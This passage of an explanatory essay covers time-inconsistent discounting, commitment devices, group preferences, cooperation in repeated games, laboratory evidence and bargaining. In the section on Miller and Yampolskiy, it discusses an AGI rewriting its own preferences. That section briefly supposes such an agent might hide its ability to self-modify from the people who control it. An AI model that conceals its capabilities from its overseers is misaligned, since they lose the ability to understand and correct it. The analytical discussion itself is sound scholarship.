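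Small departures from consistency need not do much damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that the resulting loss, measured by the agent's first list of weights, is limited by the total of the differences between its lists. Rounding errors are therefore harmless. But the total can grow with the number of decisions, so a long-lived agent can still lose a lot. In one environment they construct, each list differs only slightly from the next, yet the agent puts off a lasting benefit at every step and ends up with about one period's reward instead of a reward in almost every period.

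### What an inconsistent agent can do

An agent that expects to change its mind can bind itself by removing the option it will later be tempted to take. In the *Odyssey*, which Strotz quotes, Odysseus orders his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz himself had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner.

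An inconsistent agent would sacrifice some reward to bind itself to its plan. Ten days before the choice in the table, the agent would value 109 on day eleven as much as 100 on day ten. It would therefore give up as much as 41 of the later 150 for a guarantee that it will wait.

Strotz thought that uncertainty about their future wants and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often. The problem is worse over long periods, since a donor who ties a fund to one disease for two centuries cannot know whether the disease will still exist. Binding can also favour the present, as when someone borrows for a holiday and commits her later self to the repayments. Strotz thought people could judge sensibly between two distant dates, so he would trust them to bind themselves only if they did so a couple of years ahead.

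An agent that cannot commit to a plan can take its later choices into account. Lattimore and Hutter treat each decision as the move of a separate player with its own weights on future rewards. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose again next period. If it takes 1, next period it can take either 3, or 1 followed by 3 in the period after.

| Plan | Value by today's weights (2, 1, 2) | Value by next period's weights (3, 1) |
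|---|---|---|
| 4 now | 8 | – |
| 1 now, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 now, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

The last plan is best by today's weights. But next period the agent will prefer to take the 3, and that plan is worth only 5 by today's weights. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 now.

Foresight also helps the agent that cares only about the current step and the next. Suppose it expects to stop at every even-numbered step and continue at every odd one. At step one it continues, because it expects to collect 2/3 at step two. At step two it stops, because it knows it would not stop at step three and it gives no weight to step four. The opposite pattern, stopping at odd steps, is also self-fulfilling but gives the agent only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one self-fulfilling pattern exists in every environment they consider. Where there are several, the agent still needs a way to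 choose between them, which Lattimore and Hutter see as a reason to avoid inconsistent weights altogether.

An agent may also be able to change its preferences. Strotz supposed that most people are born with inconsistent discounting and that parents and social pressure teach them to discount at a constant rate. He thought this training changes what some people want, while others only learn to act as if they discounted at a constant rate and sometimes lapse and splurge.

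Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe how an artificial agent could do this deliberately. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.) An agent with weights 1/(1 + t) could rewrite them as

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the number of periods since the change. Each benefit then keeps the weight it had on the day of the change, so the agent satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. After ten days, it gives tomorrow 11/12 of the weight of today and waits for the 150. After a thousand days, it discounts the next day by only 0.1%. The agent has not chosen to become patient in general. It remains impatient on the day of the change, but makes itself carry out the patient plans it already had for later. If it had made the change a week later, it would have favoured that day instead, and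 nothing in its preferences shows which day is the right one.

### Whether rational agents must be consistent

Miller and Yampolskiy warn researchers not to assume that a rational artificial agent would be time-consistent. In economics, an agent is rational if it can rank all its options without cycles and chooses the one it ranks highest. An agent with weights 1/(1 + t) can meet these requirements every day. Its ranking today differs from its ranking in ten days, just as two people's preferences can differ without either person being irrational.

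Their argument is sound for this definition, which sets no rule for how preferences on different days should fit together. Someone who thinks rationality also requires an agent to carry out its plans is using a stronger definition and has to defend it. The losses in the examples above are one defence, but they show only that inconsistency can harm an agent, and an agent that can easily bind itself to its plans may lose very little.

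Miller and Yampolskiy also predict that if an agent's preferences emerge from an unpredictable process, they will almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. This is less convincing, because although most formulas based on delay do lead to inconsistency, an agent may not have such a formula at all. An agent with one fixed ranking of all possible histories of the world can weight dates in any way and still keep to its plans. The number of inconsistent formulas is also weak evidence of how often a training process would produce one.

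Access to credit also removes some inconsistency. As Miller and Yampolskiy explain, an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate discounts money at that rate. If the agent in the table could borrow at 1% a day, it would never take the 100. It could borrow 100, wait for the 150 and keep 49 after repaying the loan. It might still change its mind about when to spend the money.

Even if an agent starts out inconsistent, it has a reason to fix the problem. Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why it might not:

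- Its designers may have prevented it from changing its preferences.
- It may dislike changing them.
- It may have other ways to bind itself.
- It may want to hide its ability to change from the people who control it.
- It may have more urgent things to do.
- It may have no reliable measure of elapsed time, because clocks run at different rates when they move at different speeds or in different gravity.

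A wish to hide an ability or the pressure of urgent tasks would only delay an agent in making itself consistent. An agent with other ways to bind itself would behave consistently anyway. The problem with clocks is greatest for copies of an agent that travel separately, since a single agent can usually rely on its own clock. The most lasting obstacles are therefore a design that prevents the agent from changing itself and the agent's own dislike of changing. Miller and Yampolskiy show that designers cannot take consistency for granted, but they give little reason to expect a capable agent that is free to change itself to stay inconsistent for long.

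### Groups of consistent members

A group can be inconsistent even if none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple called Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. They make joint decisions by adding up their discounted benefits. If each can have 10 today or 15 tomorrow, the totals are

- today: 10 + 10 = 20
- tomorrow: 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5

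so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, the totals become 13 and 13.35, and they plan to wait. When the day comes, they change their minds. Constantine's weights shrink faster with delay, so Patience has more influence over plans for distant dates than over immediate choices. The couple's average discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, and it rises towards 0.8 for dates further ahead.

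In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t days away is

∫ δᵗ dδ = 1/(1 + t)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. A group of perfectly consistent people can therefore have exactly the weights that produced the reversal in the table.

Jackson and Yariv prove that other ways of combining preferences don't avoid the problem. If members have different discount factors, any collective utility function is inconsistent unless it overrides a unanimous preference or matches one member's. If the couple use a discount factor of 0.65 for every decision, they will be consistent but will sometimes reject plans they both like. A plan that brings 33 today, costs 104 tomorrow and brings 80 the day after is worth 1 to each of Constantine and Patience, but −0.8 at a factor of 0.65.

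Voting has a different defect. Jackson and Yariv show that majorities can go round in circles, as in this example of a board with three members and three budgets:

| Budget (benefits in years 1, 2, 3) | Member with δ = 0 | Member with δ = 0.5 | Member with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 9, 7, 16 | 9 | 16.5 | 32 |
| C: 8, 19, 4 | 8 | 18.5 | 31 |

Budget A beats budget B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. The board's decision depends on the order in which it votes, and a majority would prefer another budget to whichever one it adopts.

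Millner and Heal object that Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes time invariance, which requires the group to weigh its members in the same way every day. The group can be consistent if it multiplies each member's weight by her discount factor every day. If Constantine and Patience started with equal influence, their shares would be 38% and 62% after one day, and Constantine's would be below 1% after ten days.

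This looks unfair to Constantine only if one ignores how much he has already received. Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who split an inheritance equally. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves hers. A planner who gave them equal weight again ten years later would take money from Bertha and give it to Ada. A consistent planner would leave the original division alone, which Millner and Heal think most people would find fairer.

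A foundation that does not know its own hazard rate shifts its weights in the same way automatically, because each year it survives makes a low hazard more likely, in exactly the proportion that consistency requires. Trustees who disagree about how much the future matters get no such evidence, so they have to agree to shift their influence.

The evidence on real groups is mixed. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, people chose on behalf of others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of those choosing favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal reply that nobody in these experiments reconsidered an earlier plan, so the results show a failure of stationarity but not necessarily of consistency. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), which gave considerable support to a model where family members' influence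 shifts over time.

Institutions face a harder problem than couples because their members change. Millner and Heal describe a country that discovers a large oil deposit, where each generation decides how much to extract. If every generation has the same mix of patient and impatient citizens and gives them equal influence, it will reach the same compromise between them as the generation before. The same could happen to a foundation whose trustees serve short terms. Each board would prefer to spend now and start saving next year, and next year's board would prefer the same, even if every trustee kept to her own plans.

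Such a foundation could write a spending rule into its charter, let one person decide, or use a single discount factor. The charter may become outdated, the person deciding may ignore the others, and a single discount factor can lead the board to reject plans that every trustee supports. A partnership with fixed members can solve the problem more easily by dividing its assets once and letting each partner spend her own share.

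### Consistency at any level of patience

Strotz's theorem restricts how weights change with delay but not the value of δ, so even a very impatient agent can keep to its plans and have no reason to bind itself. An inconsistent agent may also care more about the distant future than a consistent one. With weights of 1/(1 + t), with t in days, an outcome a hundred days away has about 1% of the weight of an immediate one, while a consistent agent with a daily δ of 0.9 gives it about 0.003%. Strotz accepts in a footnote that a spendthrift who keeps breaking her plans may still be more cautious with money than a consistent planner with a lower discount factor.

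A consistent agent is easier to predict for anyone who knows its plans, but those plans may be hostile or short-sighted. A state that signs a treaty intending to break it as soon as that becomes profitable, and then does so, is time-consistent.

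## How patience can sustain cooperation

The main argument for expecting patient agents to prefer stable arrangements is that they give more weight to the future cooperation they could lose by cheating. Breaking a treaty brings a state a gain now, but it can also end the other side's cooperation for years. If the state is patient, that loss may outweigh the gain, so even a state willing to break the treaty as soon as that becomes profitable may never do so. Game theorists study this argument with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating.

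### Cooperation under the threat of retaliation

Suppose two fishing fleets share a stock. Every season, each fleet either keeps to a quota or overfishes, and its payoff depends on both choices:

| This fleet's choice | Other fleet keeps to the quota | Other fleet overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the quota | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Overfish | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the fleets met for only one season, each would do better by overfishing, whatever the other did. It would earn 5 instead of 3 if the other held back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other overfished. Both would therefore overfish and earn 1, although both could have earned 3 by holding back. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S create the same problem.

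Now suppose the fleets meet every season with no fixed end. Each follows a strategy called Grim, which means keeping to the quota until someone overfishes, and overfishing for ever after that. A fleet that keeps to the quota receives R every season, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A fleet that overfishes receives T once and P in every later season. It has no reason to cheat if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

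Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the cooperation threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5.

| Discount factor δ | Value of keeping to the quota | Value of overfishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 |

The threat to retaliate is credible because once both fleets expect overfishing, neither would gain by returning to the quota alone. Cooperation under Grim is therefore stable above the threshold.

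Patient fleets can also use milder punishments. Suppose that after a violation both fleets overfish for n seasons and then return to the quota. A fleet that cheats gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each season of punishment, so cheating brings no net gain if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ is at least 1. Three seasons of punishment are enough if δ is above about 0.54, and two are enough if it is above about 0.62. Milder punishments help if fleets sometimes break the quota by accident, because under Grim a single accident would end cooperation for ever.

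Patience supports cooperation here only because the other fleet retaliates. If the other fleet kept to the quota whatever happened, overfishing would earn 5 every season instead of 3, and a more patient fleet would value that extra income more.

The fleets must also expect to meet again. The δ in the threshold includes the chance of another season, as in the survival formula. A fleet that weights next season at 0.99 but sees a 50% chance that the other fleet will leave the fishery has a combined factor of 0.495, just below the threshold.

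If both fleets know which season will be the last, they have no incentive to limit their catch in any season. Neither can punish the other for overfishing in the last season, so both overfish. Restraint in the season before therefore earns no reward, so they overfish then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

### Present bias

Some agents give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Economists often model this present bias by multiplying the weight on every later period by the same number β, which is below 1. The weights are then 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Overfishing still gains T − R now, but the later losses count for less, so a fleet keeps to the quota only if

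βδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

With the payoffs above, this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + β). The threshold is 1/2 without present bias (β = 1) and rises to 2/3 if β = 0.5.

A fleet with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6 falls between these two thresholds. It plans to keep to the quota from next season onwards, because β reduces the weight of next season and all later seasons equally, and so doesn't affect how the fleet compares them. But when next season arrives, β reduces only the weight of the seasons after it, and the fleet overfishes. Its partner may see it make sincere promises and then break them.

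Delaying the payoffs would solve the problem. If the fleets received each season's income a year later, β would apply to all of it and the threshold would return to 0.5. A deposit that a fleet forfeits for overfishing could also work, provided the fleet loses it immediately. *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* (Kim, 2017) cites a theoretical paper by Chade and colleagues (2008) for the general point that present bias makes cooperation harder in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

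### Frequent dealings instead of patience

The threshold applies to the discount factor δ between one meeting and the next. At the same continuous discount rate of 10% a year, an agent has δ = e^(−0.1) = 0.905 between yearly meetings and δ = e^(−0.1/365) = 0.9997 between daily ones.

Frequent meetings can therefore make up for a lack of patience. Suppose an agent values a benefit a year away at a tenth of the same benefit now. If it meets its partner once a year, δ is 0.1 and it will cheat. If they split the year's dealings into twelve equal monthly meetings, δ rises to 0.1^(1/12), or about 0.83, and the same agent will cooperate.

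This works because each monthly deal offers a smaller gain from cheating. But more frequent dealings add little protection against a single large temptation. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an agent with yearly meetings would refuse any one-off gain worth less than about 9.5 years of the benefits of cooperation. With daily meetings, the figure rises only to 10 years.

Slow detection can also cancel the advantage. If a fleet can overfish for k seasons before the other notices, it receives T for k seasons and P afterwards, and cheating doesn't pay only if

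δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Cooperation depends on how much weight the fleets give to the date when retaliation begins. At a discount rate of 10% a year and a threshold of 0.5, overfishing is profitable if it stays hidden for more than about seven years, however often the fleets meet. Halving the time to detection through inspection would have the same effect on the threshold condition as halving both fleets' discount rates.

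### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many arrangements besides mutual cooperation. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the fishing example, each player can guarantee itself 1 a season.

If an arrangement gives each fleet more than 1 on average, a fleet that breaks it gains a limited amount once, then loses a small amount on average in every later season. As δ approaches 1, the total weight of the later seasons grows without limit, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain.

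James Friedman proved a version of the theorem in 1971 in which players punish a violation by returning to the behaviour they would choose in a single meeting. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended it to harsher punishments in 1986, adding a technical condition for games with three or more players.

The theorem applies to bad arrangements as well as good ones. The table gives the lowest discount factor δ at which each of four arrangements is stable, assuming both fleets have the same δ and overfish forever after any violation.

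| Arrangement | Average payoffs (A, B) | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Both always overfish | 1, 1 | Any |
| Both always keep to the quota | 3, 3 | 0.50 |
| A always keeps to the quota, B overfishes every other season | 1.5, 4 | 0.84 |
| Both keep to the quota only one season in ten | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.93 |

When B overfishes every other season, the arrangement is unfair to A, but A stays because an average of 1.5 is still better than 1. A less patient A would take 5 at the next opportunity and accept the consequences. Patience can therefore keep an agent in a bad arrangement. When both fleets keep to the quota only one season in ten, they miss most of what they could gain, but neither can do better by changing its own behavior alone.

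Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.95 makes the unfair and wasteful arrangements stable too, and the arrangements that were already stable remain so. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) cites a more general proof by Abreu and colleagues (1990) that the set of payoffs players can sustain never shrinks as they become more patient, if they can coordinate their actions using a public random signal.

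An arrangement can also benefit its members while harming everyone else. The same threats that protect a quota can help firms keep their prices high, and more patient firms can more easily resist the temptation to undercut each other.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't by itself explain why players choose it. Models in which successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out give conflicting results. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cite several models in which only cooperative strategies are evolutionarily stable under certain conditions. But in a model by Oscar Volij (2002), where players follow simple programs, evolution leads to permanent defection.

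### Partners with unequal patience

For both fleets to keep to the quota every season, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. Whether they can cooperate on equal terms therefore depends on the less patient fleet. If fleet A's discount factor is 0.9 and fleet B's is 0.4, B would overfish even though A would punish it forever.

A can still get some cooperation by offering B better terms. Suppose it lets B overfish every other season. In a season when B should keep to the quota, doing so is worth

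(3 + 5 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.4²) = 5.95

whereas overfishing is worth 5 + 0.4/0.6 = 5.67. B therefore keeps to the quota every other season. A also does better by accepting these terms than by returning to permanent overfishing. The more patient fleet has created a stable arrangement, but it earns much less from it than its partner does. How patience affects the terms that agents can win from each other is a question about bargaining.

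Unequal patience also gives partners a reason to trade over time. A could take a smaller share in early seasons, when B values income most, and B could repay A later. Both would prefer this to equal shares every season. But repayment may eventually leave B with less than it could get by overfishing, and B will then stop repaying.

Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in 1999 that this can make the efficient amount of trade unsustainable at any level of patience. (An arrangement is efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.) In *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (2023), Kochov and Song compare this to Ramsey's conjecture about thrifty and improvident people. Impatient people in a market borrow until they are poor, but nobody in a repeated game can force them to stay and repay, so A should lend only as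 much as B will still want to repay.

Small differences in patience can make agreement easier. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024) ran repeated coordination games, in which players gain by matching their choices but may disagree about which match is best. Giving players even slightly different discount factors reduced coordination failures, because letting the less patient player receive the higher payoff first was an obvious solution. When the differences were larger, according to the review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, less patient players received more early on and more patient players received more later.

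### Efficient arrangements that no patience can sustain

The folk theorem usually assumes that players add up discounted payoffs. Kochov and Song consider players who also care about how outcomes are linked over time. They find that many efficient arrangements can then become unsustainable, no matter how patient the players are.

Suppose A always keeps to the quota and the fleets toss a coin to decide whether B may overfish. They could toss it every season, or toss it once and follow the result forever. Either way, A expects an average of 1.5 and B expects 4. Players who add up discounted payoffs are indifferent between the two methods. But some players dislike variation from season to season more than one large risk, so they prefer the single toss.

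If both fleets have this preference, tossing the coin every season is inefficient, because both would prefer a single toss. But the single toss is not sustainable, because if A loses, it must keep to the quota forever while B overfishes. A would then earn nothing, when it could earn at least 1 a season by overfishing too. More patience doesn't help, because A has no better seasons to wait for.

Kochov and Song prove that, with such preferences, mutual cooperation in every round is the only efficient outcome of the prisoner's dilemma that players can sustain. This rules out efficient deals in which one side accepts losses now in return for gains later. They also prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain any arrangement in which no player ever expects less than its guaranteed minimum.

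The same problem arises if players become more patient as they become better off. A fleet that falls behind grows less patient and accepts more income now in exchange for less later, which puts it further behind. If players instead become less patient as they become better off, their patience alternately rises and falls. Kochov and Song find that taking turns to overfish can then be efficient and sustainable. Economists still disagree about which assumption fits people better.

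### The risk of cooperating first

The payoff S, which a fleet earns when it keeps to the quota and the other overfishes, does not appear in the cooperation threshold because the calculation assumes each fleet is sure the other will start by cooperating. A fleet that doubts this must also consider how much it would lose by cooperating alone.

Suppose it thinks the other fleet will follow Grim with probability p and will otherwise overfish every season. Compared with always overfishing, following Grim gains (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) if the other fleet also follows Grim. If the other fleet always overfishes, it loses 1, because it earns 0 instead of 1 in the first season and then retaliates. Grim is the better choice if

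p × (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − p

With p = 1/2, this requires δ ≥ 0.6. Game theorists then call cooperation risk dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to follow Grim or always defect. The general condition is

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

This threshold is always stricter than the basic one and depends heavily on S. If a fleet lost 100 in the first season by trusting the wrong partner, the risk-dominance threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.98, while the basic threshold would stay at 0.5.

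The same inequality gives the probability a fleet must assign to the other following Grim before it will cooperate. With the original payoffs, a fleet with δ = 0.5 must be certain. The required probability falls to 50% at δ = 0.6, 20% at δ = 0.75 and 6% at δ = 0.9. A patient agent can therefore risk testing an unfamiliar partner, because the loss from one bad season is small compared with the chance of a long partnership. But if a single betrayal could destroy the agent, even a very patient one may have good reason to refuse.

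### Experiments with an uncertain end

Experimenters cannot make a game last for ever, so after each round they use a die or a computer to determine at random whether there will be another. If the chance of another round is 3/4, a player who wants to maximise expected earnings should act as if δ = 0.75. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978.

Dal Bó ran an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, students played games with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives an expected length of one, two or four rounds. In the other sessions, they knew that the games would last exactly one, two or four rounds. Students met a new partner for each game. After the first three games, the cooperation rate across all rounds was about 9% with no chance of another round, 27% with a probability of 1/2 and 37% with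 a probability of 3/4.

The games with a fixed end let Dal Bó separate the shadow of the future from the effect of playing more rounds. The table shows cooperation in the first round, when students in both kinds of session expected the same number of rounds.

| Expected number of rounds | Random end | Fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |

By the fourth round, students cooperated 35% of the time when the game might continue and 11% of the time when they knew it would not. Some students still cooperated early in games with a fixed end, even though purely self-interested players who reason backwards from the final round would not.

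Dal Bó also compared two games whose payoffs gave cooperation thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45. With a continuation probability of 1/2, mutual cooperation was sustainable only in the game with the lower threshold. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in that game and in 3% in the other. When there was no chance of another round, mutual cooperation was rare in both games, so differences between the groups of students probably don't explain the gap.

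In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave players much more practice. Their 266 students at New York University each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. The temptation payoff was 50, mutual defection paid 25, and cooperating alone paid 12. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48. The last two columns show the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

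| Reward R | Basic threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% | 85% |

How cooperation changed with practice depended on δ. Where δ was below the basic threshold, first-round cooperation fell from 29% early in the sessions to about 6% later. Where δ was between the two thresholds, cooperation fell from 31% to 22%. Where δ was above both, cooperation rose from 47% to 71%, although it ended lower than it began in three of those nine sessions.

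The continuation probability also has a larger effect on experienced players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, which analyses pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. This may explain why early experiments, in which people played only one game under each condition, found such modest effects.

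By the seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 49% in experiments where it was sustainable and 14% where it was not. It averaged 56% where it was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. Rates varied widely around these averages. In two experiments with a continuation probability of 0.875, cooperation was both sustainable and risk dominant, but about 86% of players cooperated in one and only about a third in the other. The main difference was the loss from cooperating while the other player defected, which was about ten times as large in the experiment with less cooperation.

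These figures are evidence against economists' common assumption that players will cooperate whenever they can sustain it. Most of the participants in the pooled data came from studies by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

Past experience also affects trust. A player whose partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next game, usually with a different partner. Players also cooperated more after a game that happened to last longer. Two groups with the same payoffs and δ can therefore develop different habits because of early luck.

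Most players used one of three simple strategies: always defecting, Grim, or tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Grim and tit-for-tat both punish defection, so their use supports the theory's explanation of cooperation. But after one defection, two tit-for-tat players may keep punishing each other in turn, even when one of them would do better to forgive. Real players therefore do not always have good reason to carry out their threats.

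Cooperation also depends on whether players keep the same partner. Dal Bó describes an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs with a continuation probability of 0.9. Cooperation was 55% when pairs stayed together and 6% when players changed partners after every round. A persistent agent that deals with a series of strangers may last a long time but rarely meet any of them again. Unless the strangers can learn how it treated others, it has little to lose by cheating each one.

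### Whether patient people cooperate more

All these experiments change the chance of another round, so they don't show that naturally patient people are more cooperative. Curry, Price and Price (2008), in *Patience is a virtue*, tested this more directly by comparing people's discount rates with their choices in a public-good game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. People with lower discount rates contributed more.

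Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, describe growing evidence that patient people cooperate more, but it comes from games in which everyone decides at the same time. They say it is unclear whether the correlation also holds when one person has to help first and hope the other will return the favour later.

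A correlation of this kind is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the continuation probability, because patient people may also differ from impatient people in education, income or intelligence, and any of these could affect cooperation. In an experiment by Proto and colleagues (2014), described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, groups with higher scores on an intelligence test learned to cooperate when the continuation probability was high, while groups with lower scores did not. In Dal Bó's sessions with a random end, the same students played under all three probabilities, and he reversed the order in half of those sessions, so differences in character cannot explain why they cooperated more when another round was likely.

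Trust could also produce the correlation between patience and cooperation. Someone who expects others to keep their promises will be more willing to wait for a later payment, so she will seem more patient. She may also contribute more to a shared fund because she expects others to contribute. Her attitude to time need not affect either choice.

The survey finds no robust evidence that patience as a personal trait affects cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas where cooperation is sustainable. Kim explains that this is unsurprising because most experiments pay players all their earnings at the end of the session. The money arrives at the same time whether they cooperate or defect, so even a very impatient person has no reason to prefer earnings from early rounds.

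Kim therefore spread the payments out in an online experiment where people played one round a week for several weeks. Participants with stronger present bias cooperated less, but ordinary discount factors were unrelated to cooperation. This was not a clean test either, because some participants dropped out and nobody could gain experience by playing several games.

In a laboratory experiment, Kim had students make all their decisions in one session, then paid them for each round of one randomly chosen game, at weekly intervals for some students and monthly intervals for others. Those paid weekly cooperated more. The shorter interval gave the next payment more weight, just as monthly meetings raise δ compared with yearly ones, so the students did not need to be more patient people to cooperate more. A third group was also paid monthly but waited a month for the first payment, which removed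 the attraction of immediate money. This group cooperated more than the students whose monthly payments began at once, as the theory of present bias predicts. Both differences became clearer as the students gained experience.

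## When patience produces hard bargaining or conflict

The fishing fleets already knew the quota, and neither could put the other out of business. Most real partners first have to agree on terms, and some could gain a lasting advantage by attacking. Patient agents value lasting gains more, so a higher discount factor can also delay cooperation or lead to war.

### Holding out for better terms

James Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that nearly every attempt at cooperation between states starts with a bargaining problem. Several treaties would be better for both sides than no treaty, but each side prefers a different one. Two fishing fleets, for example, have to divide a quota before they can keep to it. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can keep to the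 deal or cheat.

Suppose the benefits of a quota come to 1 a year, and the fleets can split them only 60–40 or 40–60. Until they reach a deal, each loses 0.1 a year. The first fleet to give in gets the smaller share for ever. By holding out, a fleet loses 0.5 a year: the 0.4 it would get by giving in, plus the 0.1 it loses without a deal. But if the other fleet gives in first, the fleet that held out gets an extra 0.2 a year for ever, which is worth 0.2/ρ at a discount rate of ρ.

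Neither fleet knows when the other will give in. In an equilibrium with delay, each is equally willing to wait or concede, so the rate λ at which the other fleet gives in must satisfy

λ × 0.2/ρ = 0.5, or λ = 2.5ρ

Since either fleet may give in, the standoff ends at a rate of 5ρ a year and lasts 1/(5ρ) years on average. That is two years at a discount rate of 10%, 20 years at 1% and 200 years at 0.1%. Fearon's general formula for the expected delay is

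g/(ρ(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g))

where g is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two sides lose each year without one. Patience makes the better deal more valuable and a year's delay less costly, so both sides hold out for longer. The model also has equilibria in which one side gives in at once. Patience therefore makes long standoffs possible but not inevitable.

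The longer standoff is no worse for the fleets when they weigh the future at their own discount rate. At any discount rate, they expect to spend a sixth of their discounted future without a deal, and each does only as well as if it had accepted the smaller share on the first day. People who depend on the same fish but have no say in the talks may care more than the fleets do about whether overfishing lasts two years or twenty.

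Patience also gives the fleets more to argue about. Suppose cheating pays 1.5 a year and goes unnoticed for a year, after which cooperation ends. By Fearon's enforcement condition, a fleet will keep to a deal only if its share is at least

1.5 − 1.6e^(−ρ)

At a discount rate of 50%, each fleet would need more than half to keep to a deal, so no deal is enforceable. At a rate of 40%, each needs at least 43%, so the only enforceable deals are nearly equal. At 10%, a fleet would keep to a deal that gave it 5%. Patience therefore makes very unequal deals enforceable, which gives each side a reason to hold out for one in its own favour.

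Evidence from real negotiations is hard to interpret. Fearon cites several studies in which governments worried more about who would make concessions than about cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the talks at the 1978 Bonn economic summit. But governments rarely negotiate seriously over a deal they don't think they can enforce, so these studies are likely to miss the cases in which fear of cheating prevented talks altogether.

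In Fearon's model, negotiators gain less by holding out for better terms when the deal will not last as long. He therefore expects central banks to agree more quickly on a brief intervention in currency markets than on permanent rules. Negotiators could end a deadlock by giving the deal an expiry date, but they would have to bargain again later, and the threat of losing future cooperation would weaken as the date approached.

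### Patience as bargaining power

Fearon's states can choose between only two deals. If they could propose any split, one might offer the other slightly more to end the standoff. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining between two players, A and B, who take turns proposing how to divide a benefit of 1. Each refusal delays agreement by one period, and both players know each other's discount factors, δ_A and δ_B.

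Let a be the share that A keeps when A makes the proposal, and b the share that B keeps when B does. A has to offer B just enough to stop it from refusing and making its own proposal a period later, so 1 − a = δ_B × b. By the same reasoning, 1 − b = δ_A × a. Solving the two equations gives

a = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A × δ_B)

| A's discount factor | B's discount factor | A's share if A proposes first | A's share if B proposes first |
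|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 92% | 91% |

The more patient player gets more because it loses less by refusing. If both become equally patient, the split approaches 50–50. When the time between offers is very short, the players divide the benefit in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so a player with a rate of 1% gets ten times as much as one with a rate of 10%. A lower hazard rate raises the discount factor, so an agent in less danger can also win better terms.

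In the earlier model of farmers and sheriffs, patient farmers paid more because the sheriffs threatened them with later punishment. Rubinstein's players can threaten only delay, which hurts the impatient player more.

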